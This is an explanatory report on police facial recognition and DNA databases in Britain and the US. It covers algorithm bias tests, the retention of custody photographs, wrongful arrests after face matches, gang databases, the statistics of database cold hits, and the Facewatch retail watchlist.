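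Differences appeared only when NPL lowered the threshold far enough to produce errors. When the overall false positive rate was 5%, it was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women. The differences by sex and ethnicity were small enough to be due to chance, but those by age were not. This is a large improvement on Cognitec. At the same setting, the mix of probes again had a strong influence. Black women made up 29% of the top false candidates when NPL weighted the groups equally and 5% when it weighted them to match the census.

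The gap between the scores of correct and false matches may be narrower in police use than in testing. The larger gallery would probably raise the highest false-match score, and poor images would probably lower the scores of correct matches.

The new algorithm was not yet in use in March 2026, when Jones told Parliament that police would test it in operation "in the coming months". Inspectors still described a biased algorithm in November, so forces were probably using the old one during the inspection. The government has committed £26 million to the national system that will run the new algorithm.

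According to POST, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition by March 2026. The newest results for live cameras come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which replayed the 2022 video through Apollo 4. At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, only three volunteers set off false alerts, with seven alerts between them. NPL found no significant difference between groups, but a difference would have been very hard to detect with only three people.

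At a threshold of 50, ten volunteers set off 21 false alerts, and the differences by sex and ethnicity became statistically significant. Black women had the highest rate, 2.67% of walks past the camera. NPL then estimated this rate for shorter watchlists, dividing it by ten for a list of 18,000 images (about 1 in 375) and by a hundred for a list of 1,800 (about 1 in 3,700). College of Policing guidance suggests that the rate should normally be below 1 in 1,000, so NPL judged the same algorithm at the same threshold "not equitable" with the 18,000-image list and "equitable" with the 1,800-image list.

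In this verdict, "equitable" means that false alerts are rare enough to be acceptable, even if they are unequal. No White volunteer set off a false alert at this threshold, and shortening the list would not narrow the relative gap. The verdict on the longer list is also uncertain, because the rate for Black women is 2.67% with a standard error of 1.73 percentage points.

Unlike Mansfield's calculation for NEC, this one adjusts for the watchlist's size but not its composition. It assumes that Black women make up a sixth of the list, as they do in the test gallery. If they made up half of a list of 1,800, and the software confused them only with one another, their false alert rate would triple to about 1 in 1,250, just inside the guideline.

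## Who is in criminal databases, and who stays in them?

People usually enter a police database because officers arrest them. Whether they leave depends on the deletion rules. In England and Wales, those rules are strict for DNA and weak for photographs, although police collect both from the same people.

### Photographs that outlast an arrest

In 2012, the High Court in London ruled that the Metropolitan Police was acting unlawfully by keeping custody photographs of people who had not been convicted. According to Computer Weekly, the court ruled this way because the police treated these people like convicted offenders and because the six-year retention period was disproportionate.

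The government responded five years later with the Home Office's *Custody Image Review* (2017), which recommended that people without a conviction should be able to ask for deletion, and that chief officers should normally agree. Few people ask; Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, cite an estimate of fewer than 5,300 requests a year. Campaigners told them that forces add tens of thousands of innocent people's images each year. Police said that they have to remove images one at a time because their computer systems are old, and that they lack the resources to do it.

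The biometrics commissioners, who oversee police use of biometric data, have objected repeatedly. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that the first commissioner learned in 2014 that police had already uploaded 12 million custody images and switched on face search five days earlier. His successor, Paul Wiles, said in 2017 that automatic deletion "could be built into" the national database (Biometric Update, *UK biometrics commissioner criticizes plans for custody images database*). In 2021 the third commissioner found that forces kept the vast majority of images indefinitely, whether or not the person was convicted. The commissioner's report for the year to March 2024 found that forces were still keeping and using pictures of people who had never been charged.

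The police can delete these images, as Police Scotland does. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) explains that when someone with no earlier conviction is arrested but not convicted, Police Scotland removes their picture from both its own system and the Police National Database. The same review concluded that the national database contained hundreds of thousands of illegally kept images from England and Wales. Big Brother Watch believes there are millions. Nobody has an exact figure, because the police often hold several images of one person and do not know how many people the database covers.

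Keeping a photograph also matters more now than at the time of the ruling. Police ran 3,360 face searches of the national database in 2014 and now run about 300,000 a year, so each searchable photograph is searched nearly 90 times as often.

Searches of the database also miss some people they should find. Only 16 million of its 19 million custody images were searchable by face at the time of the Scottish review. Many Scottish pictures taken between 2019 and 2024 were unusable because a software fault and heavy compression had left the files too small. A search could therefore miss a convicted offender in Scotland and return someone in England whose picture the police should have deleted.

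In April 2026 the rules still consisted of a code of practice and police guidance. Jones (2026), in *Police Custody*, told Parliament that the government intended to introduce a new legal framework. In July the home secretary said ministers were still refining it, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

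In 2021 someone attacked Alvi Choudhury, then a student, on a night out in Portsmouth. Police mistook him for a suspect, arrested him and took his photograph, which they kept after releasing him without charge.

In January 2026 Thames Valley Police searched the national database for a man filmed during a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, and facial recognition software matched him to Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer who lived about 100 miles away in Southampton. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that officers handcuffed Choudhury at his parents' home and held him for almost ten hours, although he offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. Choudhury said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard.

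The force told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It also denied that the arrest was unlawful, because an officer had compared the pictures and judged that they matched. The Home Office relies on human review as a safeguard, but in this case the officer's review failed to catch the mistaken match.

In *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See*, Choudhury's lawyer, Gould, argues that Choudhury would never have been arrested if he had known to ask for deletion in 2021. This is almost certainly right, since nothing else connected Choudhury to the burglary. But deletion might only have moved the problem to someone else, because a search that always returns a list of candidates would have put another face in his place. That face would probably have looked less like the burglar and been easier to reject.

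Even a low-ranked search result can lead to an arrest. According to Wilding, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers wrongly arrested after he ranked 32nd in a search for a stalking suspect.

### DNA databases

British police usually take a DNA sample when they arrest someone for a recordable offence, which roughly means one that can lead to prison. In England and Wales, a 2012 law then limits how long they can keep the resulting profile if no conviction follows. Gould summarises the rules:

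- After an arrest for a minor offence, police must destroy the profile.
- After an arrest for a serious offence without a charge, they must also delete it, unless the biometrics commissioner lets them keep it for up to three years.
- After a charge for a serious offence, they can keep it for three years.
- A judge can extend the limit for serious offences to five years.

The Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board (2025), which oversees the UK's National DNA Database, reports that police and laboratories added 335,933 profiles of individuals in the year to March 2025 and deleted 157,392. Only 556 of the deletions came under the guidance that lets people apply to have their records removed. If deleting DNA profiles depended on people asking, as deleting photographs largely does, most of the other deletions would probably not have happened.

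The database covered an estimated 6.15 million people in March 2025. Black people make up 7.5% of it and 4% of the UK population, according to *Failure to properly record ethnicity on DNA database is 'concerning'* (Jacques, 2025). Taken at face value, these figures mean that roughly 17% of Black people are on file, compared with 9% of the whole population. The gap is smaller than in the earlier invented example of 30% and 10%, but it has the same effect. The 17% and 9% figures are rough because some people on file have died or live abroad, and because the officer who takes the sample decides which ethnicity to record. Scotland's own DNA database does not record ethnicity, so nobody can check it for the same imbalance.

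Not every minority is over-represented. *The Racial Composition of Forensic DNA Databases* (Murphy and Tong, 2020) cites official British figures from 2018–20 in which Asian people made up 5.3% of those on file, less than their share of the population of England and Wales.

Murphy and Tong also produced the best available figures for the United States, where the FBI's national DNA database contains no demographic information. They asked all 50 states for the racial composition of their own databases. Seven supplied figures, which covered 5.6 million profiles, about a third of the national total.

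| State | Black share of population | Black share of DNA profiles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 6.5% | 17% | 2.6 |
| Florida | 17% | 35% | 2.1 |
| Indiana | 9.8% | 26% | 2.7 |
| Maine | 1.6% | 3.9% | 2.4 |
| Nevada | 10% | 25.6% | 2.6 |
| South Dakota | 2.4% | 6% | 2.5 |
| Texas | 12.8% | 29.1% | 2.3 |

Across the seven states, 23.6% of the profiles came from Black people, who make up 13.4% of the US population. This understates the imbalance, because almost half the profiles came from California, where the Black population is relatively small. Murphy and Tong also used state laws and statistics on arrests, convictions and prisons to estimate that 34% of profiles nationwide came from Black people. An often-quoted figure of 40% seems to go back to a 2006 article that assumed the database matched felony convictions.

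The representation of other groups varied more. Native Americans made up 9% of South Dakota's population and 22% of its profiles. Asian people made up nearly 15% of California's population and less than 1% of its profiles. The figures for Hispanic people are unreliable. Florida classed 2.4% of its profiles as Hispanic, although 26.1% of its residents are Hispanic.

### Reaching people through their relatives

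A DNA database can also lead police to people who are not in it, through familial searches for close relatives. The 2006 article estimated that, with such searches, police could use the US database to find 6.6 million African Americans, or about 17% of them, compared with 4% of white Americans. It assumed that 1.1 million African Americans were on file and that each had five living close relatives. Counting relatives multiplies both groups by six, so it leaves the ratio between them unchanged but extends the disparity to millions of people who were never arrested. The estimate probably double-counts some people, because relatives of one person on file may be on file themselves.

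Familial searching is rare in Britain. Police carried out 39 such searches in the year to March 2025, and each needed approval from the chair of the database's strategy board or a nominee.

Genetic genealogy databases skew the other way: most people in them paid for a test out of curiosity about their ancestry, and in the United States they are disproportionately white. Investigators upload a crime-scene profile to a website where people look for relatives, find distant cousins of the suspect and work through family trees. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018) analysed data from 1.28 million customers of one testing company. They estimated that about 60% of searches for Americans of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative, and that a database covering about 2% of a population could provide such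 a match for nearly everyone in that population.

Finding a suspect through a third cousin can take a lot more work, so genealogy does not offset the imbalance in police databases, which officers search routinely. But it shows that the imbalance comes from how people are enrolled rather than from anything about DNA.

### Gang lists

A gang database can include people whom nobody has accused of a specific crime. CalGang, a database shared by police across California, generally required officers to record at least two listed signs of gang membership before adding someone. These included admitting membership, having certain tattoos, wearing gang clothing and spending time with known members.

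The California State Auditor (2016), in *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System*, examined a database of about 150,000 people, roughly two-thirds of them Latino and a fifth Black. The auditors checked the files of 100 people and found that police lacked adequate support for including 13 of them. Of the 563 signs of gang membership recorded for these 100 people, 131 lacked adequate support. The database also listed 42 people whose recorded dates of birth made them less than a year old when police added them. Police had recorded 28 of the 42 as admitting gang membership. CalGang was supposed to drop people after five years without new information, but more than 600 had later removal dates, many of them over a century away.

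California put its justice department in charge of the database in 2017. In 2020, after prosecutors charged Los Angeles officers with falsifying records, the state blocked other police forces from using the city police's entries.

London's Gangs Matrix gave each person listed a score for the risk of violence. *Trapped in the Matrix* (Amnesty International, 2018) reported that the database listed 3,806 people in October 2017 and that 78% of them were Black. According to police figures, Black people accounted for 27% of those responsible for serious youth violence. This comparison is more informative than one with the general population because groups may offend at different rates, but it is still imperfect because gang membership and youth violence differ.

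The data protection regulator found in 2018 that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders. Some boroughs also kept informal lists of people the police had removed from the Matrix. In 2022 the Metropolitan Police settled a legal challenge and accepted that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully. It replaced the Matrix in 2024 with a different system for assessing violent offenders.

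### Does the database reinforce itself?

Critics worry about a feedback loop, which for photographs would work like this:

1. Police arrest members of one group more often than members of another.
2. They photograph the people they arrest and keep the pictures, even if no charge follows.
3. Later searches can return the people on file but cannot return equally similar strangers who are not.
4. Some of the people returned are arrested again, and police take another photograph.

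Choudhury's case includes every step except the first, which concerns groups. He now has a second custody photograph and fears it will lead to more wrongful arrests. His fear is reasonable, because the photograph is another image that the software could match to a suspect who resembles him.

One case shows that the loop can happen but not how often, and the police have collected little of the data needed to find out. When Wilding and Milmo asked the Metropolitan Police how many arrests had resulted from face searches of stored images, the force said it had no such data. The Scottish review found that Police Scotland did not track the accuracy of matches or how many led to arrests.

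The number of searches sets an upper limit on the harm from false matches. If each of the roughly 300,000 searches a year led to one wrongful arrest, the average searchable image would have about a 2% chance a year of causing one. The true average must be far lower, though the chance is higher than average for groups whose members the algorithm confuses more often. False matches therefore probably explain little of the racial imbalance in the database, though they are serious for the people arrested.

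Correct matches could have a larger effect. Suppose two people commit the same crime and both leave DNA, but only one is on file because of an earlier arrest. Police can identify that person at once, while the other may never be caught. If one group is on file more often, its offenders will be caught more often even if both groups offend equally. Crime statistics will then show a difference in offending that partly reflects the database. The effect follows from how the search works, but nobody can measure its size without knowing who committed the unsolved crimes.

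Both kinds of match lead to people already on file, so they do not directly add new people to the database. They are more likely to keep the same people in it, since a new conviction can justify keeping a record longer. The disparity among first-time entrants must have another cause. *Racial Disparities in Databanking DNA Profiles* argues that successive steps in the criminal justice system create and magnify it.

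Gang lists may reinforce themselves more directly. If police stop someone because he is on the list and record that he was with another listed person, the stop can become a reason to keep him on it. CalGang's five-year limit restarted whenever new information was added, so repeated stops could extend an entry indefinitely.

### The case for keeping people on file

Supporters can reply that a police database is supposed to reflect offending, so it need not mirror the population. About 80% of the people on the UK's DNA database are men, and few people see that as evidence of bias against men.

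The database also helps the police to solve serious crimes. In the year to March 2025, 65.7% of newly loaded crime-scene profiles matched someone on file, and routine searches linked people to 460 homicides and attempted homicides and 529 rapes. DNA plays a small part in policing overall. The strategy board's *Forensic Information Databases annual report 2023 to 2024* (2024) puts the number of matches at 0.3% of all recorded crimes, but 24.9% of homicides and attempted homicides. A match does not always identify the offender, but losing these leads would make serious crimes harder to solve.

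Missed identifications may harm some groups of victims more than others. Murphy and Tong discuss another author's argument that expanding DNA databases could help Black women, because Black men commit 85.8% of the rapes and sexual assaults against them. If most violence occurs within groups, attackers are less likely to be identified when their victims belong to a group with few members on file. Calling every over-represented group a victim of the database ignores the benefit to crime victims in that group.

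The argument is good for DNA from convicted offenders but weaker for photographs of people who were never convicted. Police Scotland's 3,813 face searches of the national database in 2023–24 produced only 57 leads, a much lower rate than DNA provides. Arrests are also an unreliable measure of offending, as Choudhury's first arrest shows.

### Deletion or universal enrolment

The DNA rules suggest that police can delete profiles promptly without losing much. Officers search the DNA of everyone they arrest against all stored crime-scene profiles, even if they later delete it, so they can link a person to a past crime without keeping the profile for years. They lose only the chance to identify that person in a future crime, and the match rate remains high even with deletions. Police could handle photographs in a similar way, although face matches would need much more careful checking.

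Deleting the profiles of people without convictions would do less to reduce the racial imbalance. Maine was the only one of Murphy and Tong's seven states that did not take DNA on arrest, yet the Black share of its profiles was 2.4 times the Black share of its population, similar to the ratios in the other six. Britain's DNA database also remains skewed after more than a decade of such deletions. The Maine figures are small, but the two cases suggest that removing innocent people protects them without changing a database's racial composition much.

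Universal enrolment would remove the imbalance. In 2003, the legal scholars Kaye and Smith proposed a DNA database of the whole population, partly because a database of convicted people would be racially distorted. If everyone were on file, offenders from every group would be equally easy to identify from a sample. A search would also be less likely to return an innocent person, since the actual offender would be in the database.

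Murphy and Tong quote an opponent's reply that most matches in a universal database would still identify minorities, as long as police concentrated on certain crimes and neighbourhoods. This is a sound objection to calling such a database neutral. In the earlier example, one group was three times as likely to be on file and three times as likely to be the subject of a search. Universal enrolment would remove only the first disparity.

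A full face database would also give each probe many more lookalikes. The UK is already moving in this direction. Police search passport and immigration photographs, and a bill before Parliament in April 2026 would have opened the way to searches of driving licence pictures. A full DNA database would require samples from about 60 million people in the UK who are not on file, most of whom have given the police no reason to suspect them. Deleting the records of people without convictions is a far smaller step, and for photographs in England and Wales it would mostly mean complying with a 2012 ruling.

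## What does a match in a large database prove?

A database match with the same similarity score can be strong evidence in one investigation and weak evidence in another. Its strength depends on how the police came to compare the two images and how likely the culprit was to be in the database.

### The same score from a different search

Suppose a matcher wrongly links one in a million pairs of images of different people, and correctly links 99% of pairs of images of the same person. A witness has named a suspect, and detectives think there is a 10% chance that he is the man in a security video. The software compares his photograph with the video and reports a match. A match is 990,000 times as likely if he is the man in the video as if he is not, so the detectives can now be almost certain that he is.

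Now suppose the police have no suspect and search a million stored photographs. On average, one stranger will match, whether or not the culprit is on file. An officer who thinks such a match has only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong is confusing the error rate of a single comparison with that of the whole search.

Wrong candidates also tend to score higher in a large gallery, because it holds closer lookalikes. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019) notes this in searches of mugshot galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people. A resemblance that would be remarkable among 500 people may be ordinary for the top candidate among 12 million. Ranking first proves even less when the search has no minimum score, because such a search always returns someone.

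The similarity score has no fixed meaning. In NIST's tests, typical scores for wrong candidates were in the thousands with one algorithm and below 0.1 with another. Some products show a percentage, which is easy to mistake for the probability that the match is right. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that the two may not correspond. They probably don't, because a similarity score compares two images and doesn't account for whether the culprit is in the gallery.

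### How often is a match right?

Police use the same invented matcher to run 1,000 searches, each for a different culprit, in a database of one million people. If half the culprits are on file, the software correctly matches 99% of those 500, or 495. It also produces about one false match per search, or about 1,000 in total. So 495 of the 1,495 matches are correct, about one in three.

| Culprits on file | Correct matches | False matches | Share of all matches that are right | Share right when a search returns only one match |
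|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 198 | 1,000 | 17% | 20% |
| 50% | 495 | 1,000 | 33% | 50% |
| 80% | 792 | 1,000 | 44% | 79% |

The last column is higher because a lone match also shows that nobody else in the database matched. About 37% of searches produce no false match, so when half the culprits are on file, around 182 of the 495 searches that find the culprit return nobody else. Another 186 searches miss the culprit and return exactly one stranger. A lone match is therefore right about half the time.

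Matches can be less reliable for one group than for another even if the matcher treats both equally. Suppose 80% of culprits from group A are on file, but only 20% of culprits from group B. A match is then right 44% of the time in a search for someone from A and 17% of the time in a search for someone from B. Detectives who learned to trust the system on cases involving A would trust it far too much on cases involving B. So a group can suffer from being rare in the database as well as from being common in it, although members of a rare group are less likely to be wrongly returned.

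This comparison assumes that a search for someone from either group produces the same number of false matches. If the software confuses people only with others of their own group, the gap can disappear. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and everyone in A, guilty or innocent, is four times as likely to be on file as someone in B. Searches for people in A then produce four times as many correct matches and four times as many false ones, so a match is equally reliable for both groups. Real databases probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

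A larger database should contain more of the culprits, but it also contains more lookalikes, and their number can keep growing even after every culprit is on file. With ten million records and the same threshold, each search would produce ten false matches, and even if half the culprits were still on file, fewer than 5% of matches would be right.

### The dispute over DNA "cold hits"

Forensic statisticians argued about this problem with DNA long before police searched databases of faces. A cold hit is a DNA match that leads police to someone they had no other reason to suspect. Experts usually report its strength as a random match probability, the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would have the same profile as the crime-scene sample. This chance is so small for a complete modern profile that the size of the database hardly matters, but the size can matter a great deal when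 the sample is old or damaged.

*The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (US National Research Council, 1996) advised experts to multiply the random match probability by the number of people in the database, because each person is another chance for a coincidental match. *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, by the statisticians Balding and Donnelly (1996), argued that the search makes the evidence slightly stronger, because if only one person matches, everyone else in the database is ruled out, which leaves fewer people who could be guilty.

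An extreme case favours Balding and Donnelly. If a database contained everyone who could have committed a crime, and exactly one person matched, that match would identify the culprit. Yet the Council's rule would multiply the match probability by the size of the database, which here is as large as it could be, and make the match look almost worthless.

The dispute became a practical one in the trial of John Puckett. In 2008, a California jury convicted him of murdering Diana Sylvester, a nurse, in San Francisco in 1972. Police had found him by searching a state database of about 338,000 offenders. The sample had deteriorated, so the laboratory could compare only part of the profile, and the random match probability was 1 in 1.1 million. Felch and Dolan reported in the Los Angeles Times that the jury heard this figure but not the figure of about one in three that the Council's rule produces.

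If nobody in the database left the sample, the expected number of coincidental matches is 338,000 divided by 1.1 million, or 0.31, and the chance of at least one is about 26%. Neither number is the probability that Puckett was innocent, because both are calculated as if the murderer were not in the database. The jury had to decide how likely it was that Puckett left the sample, given that he matched and the others did not.

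Answering that question requires a starting assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that two million men, including everyone in the database, could have committed the murder, and that each was equally likely to have done so.

- If police had tested Puckett alone, about 1.8 of the other men would be expected to match by coincidence. The chance that Puckett was the source would be 1 / (1 + 1.8), or about 35%.
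- After the search, only the 1.66 million men outside the database could still be the source instead of him. About 1.5 of them would be expected to match, so the chance rises to 1 / (1 + 1.5), or about 40%.

The Council's figure gives the same answer when used correctly. This emerged when the statistician Anders Stockmarr defended the figure in 1999 and Philip Dawid replied. A single match is about 3.3 times (1 / 0.31) as likely if the murderer is in the database as if he is not. But before the search, the odds that he was in it were 338,000 to 1,662,000, or about one to five. Multiplying those odds by 3.3 gives about 0.66 to 1, which is again a probability of 40%.

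So the mathematics contains no contradiction, and Balding and Donnelly were right about the question before a jury. But their effect is small, and it was probably smaller in Puckett's case than in the example, because many of the offenders on file must have been children in 1972 or not yet born, so ruling them out gave the jury no new information. The 40% is also not an estimate of his guilt, since the jury heard other evidence, including about sexual assaults he had committed.

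The Council's figure is still useful to anyone deciding whether to run such searches. It also helps prevent a serious misunderstanding, because a juror who hears only "1 in 1.1 million" may take it as the chance that the defendant is innocent. California's Supreme Court nonetheless ruled in *People v. Nelson* (2008) that prosecutors in cold-hit cases may present the random match probability, reasoning that the trial concerns the defendant and not the database.

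Balding and Donnelly's argument gives much less support to face searches. A good DNA comparison reliably excludes people who do not match, but a search with a blurred image can easily miss the culprit even when he is on file, so the absence of other matches does not rule out the other people in the database. Many face searches also return a long list rather than a single match, and nobody can state a random match probability for a particular grainy picture with any confidence.

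### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI, which searched a database covering tens of millions of people. The software returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

Three FBI examiners concluded that the print was Mayfield's. Spanish police told the FBI in April that their comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its identification and arrested him in May as a material witness. An independent expert appointed by the court agreed with the FBI. On the same day, Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, and the US government later apologised and paid him $2 million.

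*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's inspector general, found that the two prints were unusually similar, and that searching a very large database for the closest prints makes such a confusing near match more likely. It also found that the examiners had reasoned in a circle. After seeing Mayfield's print, they began to find details in the blurred Madrid print that his had suggested, and they explained away the differences. The examiners did not know at first that Mayfield was a Muslim, but the inspector general thought this had probably contributed to the laboratory's later failure to reconsider the match.

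This case should worry anyone who relies on human review of face matches. The examiners were specialists with plenty of time, working on a major investigation, and an outside expert made the same mistake. Software that searches millions of records for the closest resemblance picks out the innocent people a reviewer is most likely to confuse with the culprit.

### Arrests after face searches

The woman mentioned earlier who spent almost six months in jail is Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. According to the Federation of American Scientists, police arrested her while she was babysitting four children and accused her of bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She could not pay her bills from jail and lost her home. ID Tech reports that Fargo faces a lawsuit over an arrest, apparently hers, that was linked to a face match.

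Two other cases come from the Jacksonville area of Florida. According to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), an algorithm flagged Robert Dillon, 52, as the man who had tried to lure a child under twelve at a McDonald's. News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026) reports that police called it a 93% match. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph out of a lineup, and police obtained a warrant, although Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.

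Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* accuses the police of concealing evidence that he could not have committed the crime. ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* adds that he had told the police he had never been to the town, and that a search of licence-plate cameras had not found his car near the restaurant. These are one side's allegations, and no court has yet ruled on them.

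*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) identifies the other man only as "Nick", aged 38. An investigation by the Jacksonville sheriff's officers cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter. A judge later ordered officials to expunge the case, but a police report that should have been removed remained.

The South Wales man who ranked 32nd in a search for a stalking suspect had a similarity score of 37.3%, far below the 70% considered reasonable. The operator still reported him as a possible match, according to One Pump Court's *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, an account by his own barrister's chambers. Officers handcuffed him, searched his home and car and downloaded data from his devices. They also ran immigration checks on him, although he is British. After about 13 hours, his solicitor asked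 to see the suspect's picture and saw at once that it showed someone else. The police agreed, and in late November 2025 the force accepted his offer to settle.

### Which part of the system failed?

None of these people would have become a suspect if the database had not held their photograph. Dillon's picture may have been on file because of earlier arrests for drunk driving and a bar fight, which Biometric Update reports in *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Alvi Choudhury's photograph came from an arrest that was itself a mistake. Bot Mutiny notes that the British inspectors who reported in November 2026 found that police had kept custody images they should have deleted, so some of the people at risk should not have been in the database.

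The algorithm's part varied much more. It gave Dillon a high score, and a better algorithm might have separated him from the suspect. In South Wales, the candidate's low rank and low score were both good reasons to discard him, and a threshold of 70% would have removed him from the list, so it would be unfair to blame the algorithm for that arrest. Sometimes the probe image is too poor for any algorithm to match reliably. The Federation of American Scientists describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face.

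Investigators had the last chance to prevent each arrest, and the evidence they needed was often easy to see. Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the video was not pregnant. Choudhury told Wilding and Booth that the officers who came to interview him admitted they could see he was not the suspect. If so, comparing the two pictures carefully before the arrest would have spared him the night in custody.

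A photo lineup can make a bad match seem more reliable than it is. ACLU of Minnesota explains that a lineup typically puts the face from the search beside five "filler" photographs of other people. The software chose that face because it resembles the culprit, so a witness is likely to pick it even if the person is innocent. ACLU of Minnesota links this to the wrongful arrests of Woodruff, Michael Oliver and Robert Williams in Detroit, where police obtained warrants based on a false match and a lineup.

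Such a lineup may add little, as a hypothetical example shows. In this example, a match has a one-in-three chance of being right, and witnesses pick the true culprit 80% of the time. If an innocent suspect looked no more like the culprit than the five fillers do, a witness would pick him at most one time in six, and a positive identification would raise the chance of guilt to about 70%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick half the time, the chance rises only to about 44%. Evidence unrelated to appearance is far more useful. A phone record or a licence-plate sighting that would fit only one innocent person in 100 would raise the same one-in-three chance to about 98%.

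South Wales Police and Gwent Police now require this kind of check. Under their *Standard Operating Procedure for the use of Retrospective Facial Recognition Technology (RFR)* (2025), the investigating officer must review the match and look for corroboration in other evidence before an arrest, and must also follow reasonable leads that point away from the person identified. A senior officer approved this version on 27 November 2025, around the time of the settlement, so it may not have applied when officers arrested the man who ranked 32nd. However, his claim accused them of breaking the force's facial recognition policies.

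### The Kentucky ruling

A written policy did not prevent the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio either. In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the case the following year, after he showed he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his complaint that the department's own rules treat a face match only as a lead, and that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, failed to verify the match. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

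In the November 2026 ruling that let the suit proceed, Judge S. Chad Meredith also refused to give Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage, ID Tech reports, citing Reuters. Qualified immunity protects US officials unless they violated clearly established law. The judge saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

The ruling does not find Kilmer liable, and a decision by one district judge does not bind other courts. But its point about the warrant seems the most useful part. A judge who reads that software "identified" a suspect cannot tell whether the police compared two photographs or searched millions, whether the suspect ranked first or 32nd, or whether the software had a threshold. All of these affect how likely the match is to be right, and the police can easily include them in the warrant application.

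### How many wrongful arrests?

The best count of these wrongful arrests in the United States comes from the ACLU of Florida, which reported at least 15 in June 2026, including Dillon's. That is consistent with ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, which lists a Ms Williams and at least 13 other people. The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine by March. News4JAX attributes a count of more than two dozen since 2019 to Dillon's lawyers, but the ACLU is itself representing Dillon, so the lower number seems safer.

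The total has probably risen since June. The ACLU of Maryland names nine states where police are known to have caused such arrests, but not Kentucky, so its count may not include Osorio. It may also leave out Nick, whose story appeared in September.

These numbers can't be used to calculate an error rate. Nobody knows how many face searches or resulting arrests there have been nationwide, though New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests with the help of face searches in five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Dividing 15 by a national total would make mistakes look extremely rare, but the 15 are people whose cases became public, often because they had a strong alibi and a lawyer. The count would not include someone who never learned that a face search had led to the arrest, or who pleaded guilty to avoid a longer sentence.

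The number of lawsuits also cannot show whether the technology is getting better or worse, because police may be running more searches and lawyers may be getting better at recognising the cases. A usable rate would have to come from the police. The new procedure in South Wales and Gwent requires staff to log the outcome of every comparison and provides for annual audits, so at least those two forces should be able to calculate one.

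## What happens when the record is wrong or missing?

On 24 May 2025 the manager of a Home Bargains shop in Salford told Danielle Horan to leave. Soon afterwards, staff surrounded her at another branch, where she had gone with her 81-year-old mother. The software had recognised her correctly. She was on the Facewatch watchlist because the first shop had reported her for stealing toilet rolls on 8 May, but her bank account showed that she had paid for them.

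Asian Trader's *Woman faces humiliation as falsely marked as shoplifter* quotes Facewatch as saying that there was "no error whatsoever" with its face recognition and that someone in the shop had made a mistake. This appears to be true, since the false accusation was already in the database when the woman walked in.

### Getting onto a shop watchlist, and off it

Facewatch's privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy* (as of April 2025), requires only reasonable suspicion for an entry, not a conviction or even a police report. A shop uploads a picture with a witness statement, and Facewatch checks that the statement describes an offence and gives reasonable grounds for suspecting the person pictured. The entry lasts up to 12 months after the last recorded incident, or two years if the incident involved a weapon, an injury or a threat of either.

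According to the notice, Facewatch reviews every incident, so Horan's entry presumably passed review. A reviewer who reads a sincere but mistaken statement has little to check it against, because the proof of payment is in the shop's till or the customer's bank account.

Other shops then receive alerts about the same person. In 2022 Biometric Update reported a sharing distance of 8 miles in London and up to 46 miles in rural areas. A shop that gets an alert sees pictures of the person, the type of offence and any warning about violence, but it cannot open an incident report that another shop uploaded. Its staff can judge whether the customer is the person in the picture, but not whether that person stole anything. Facewatch also checks alerts with a second algorithm and its own analysts, but they only compare the faces again.

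Someone on the list can ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected, request deletion and complain to the Information Commissioner's Office. But first they have to find out they are on it. The notice provides for signs at the shop door but not for contacting the people shops add. Horan had to email both companies repeatedly before she learned what she was accused of stealing. Facewatch says it removed her data as soon as it heard she had paid.

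Facewatch also removes an incident after a finding of no crime, a not-guilty verdict or the end of proceedings. This does little for people in Horan's position, because there will be no such outcome if the shop never calls the police. Horan was also lucky to have a bank record. A customer who paid in cash might need the shop's own video, which in Byron Long's case was due to be deleted within days. An entry can therefore remain for most of a year after the evidence that would disprove it is gone.

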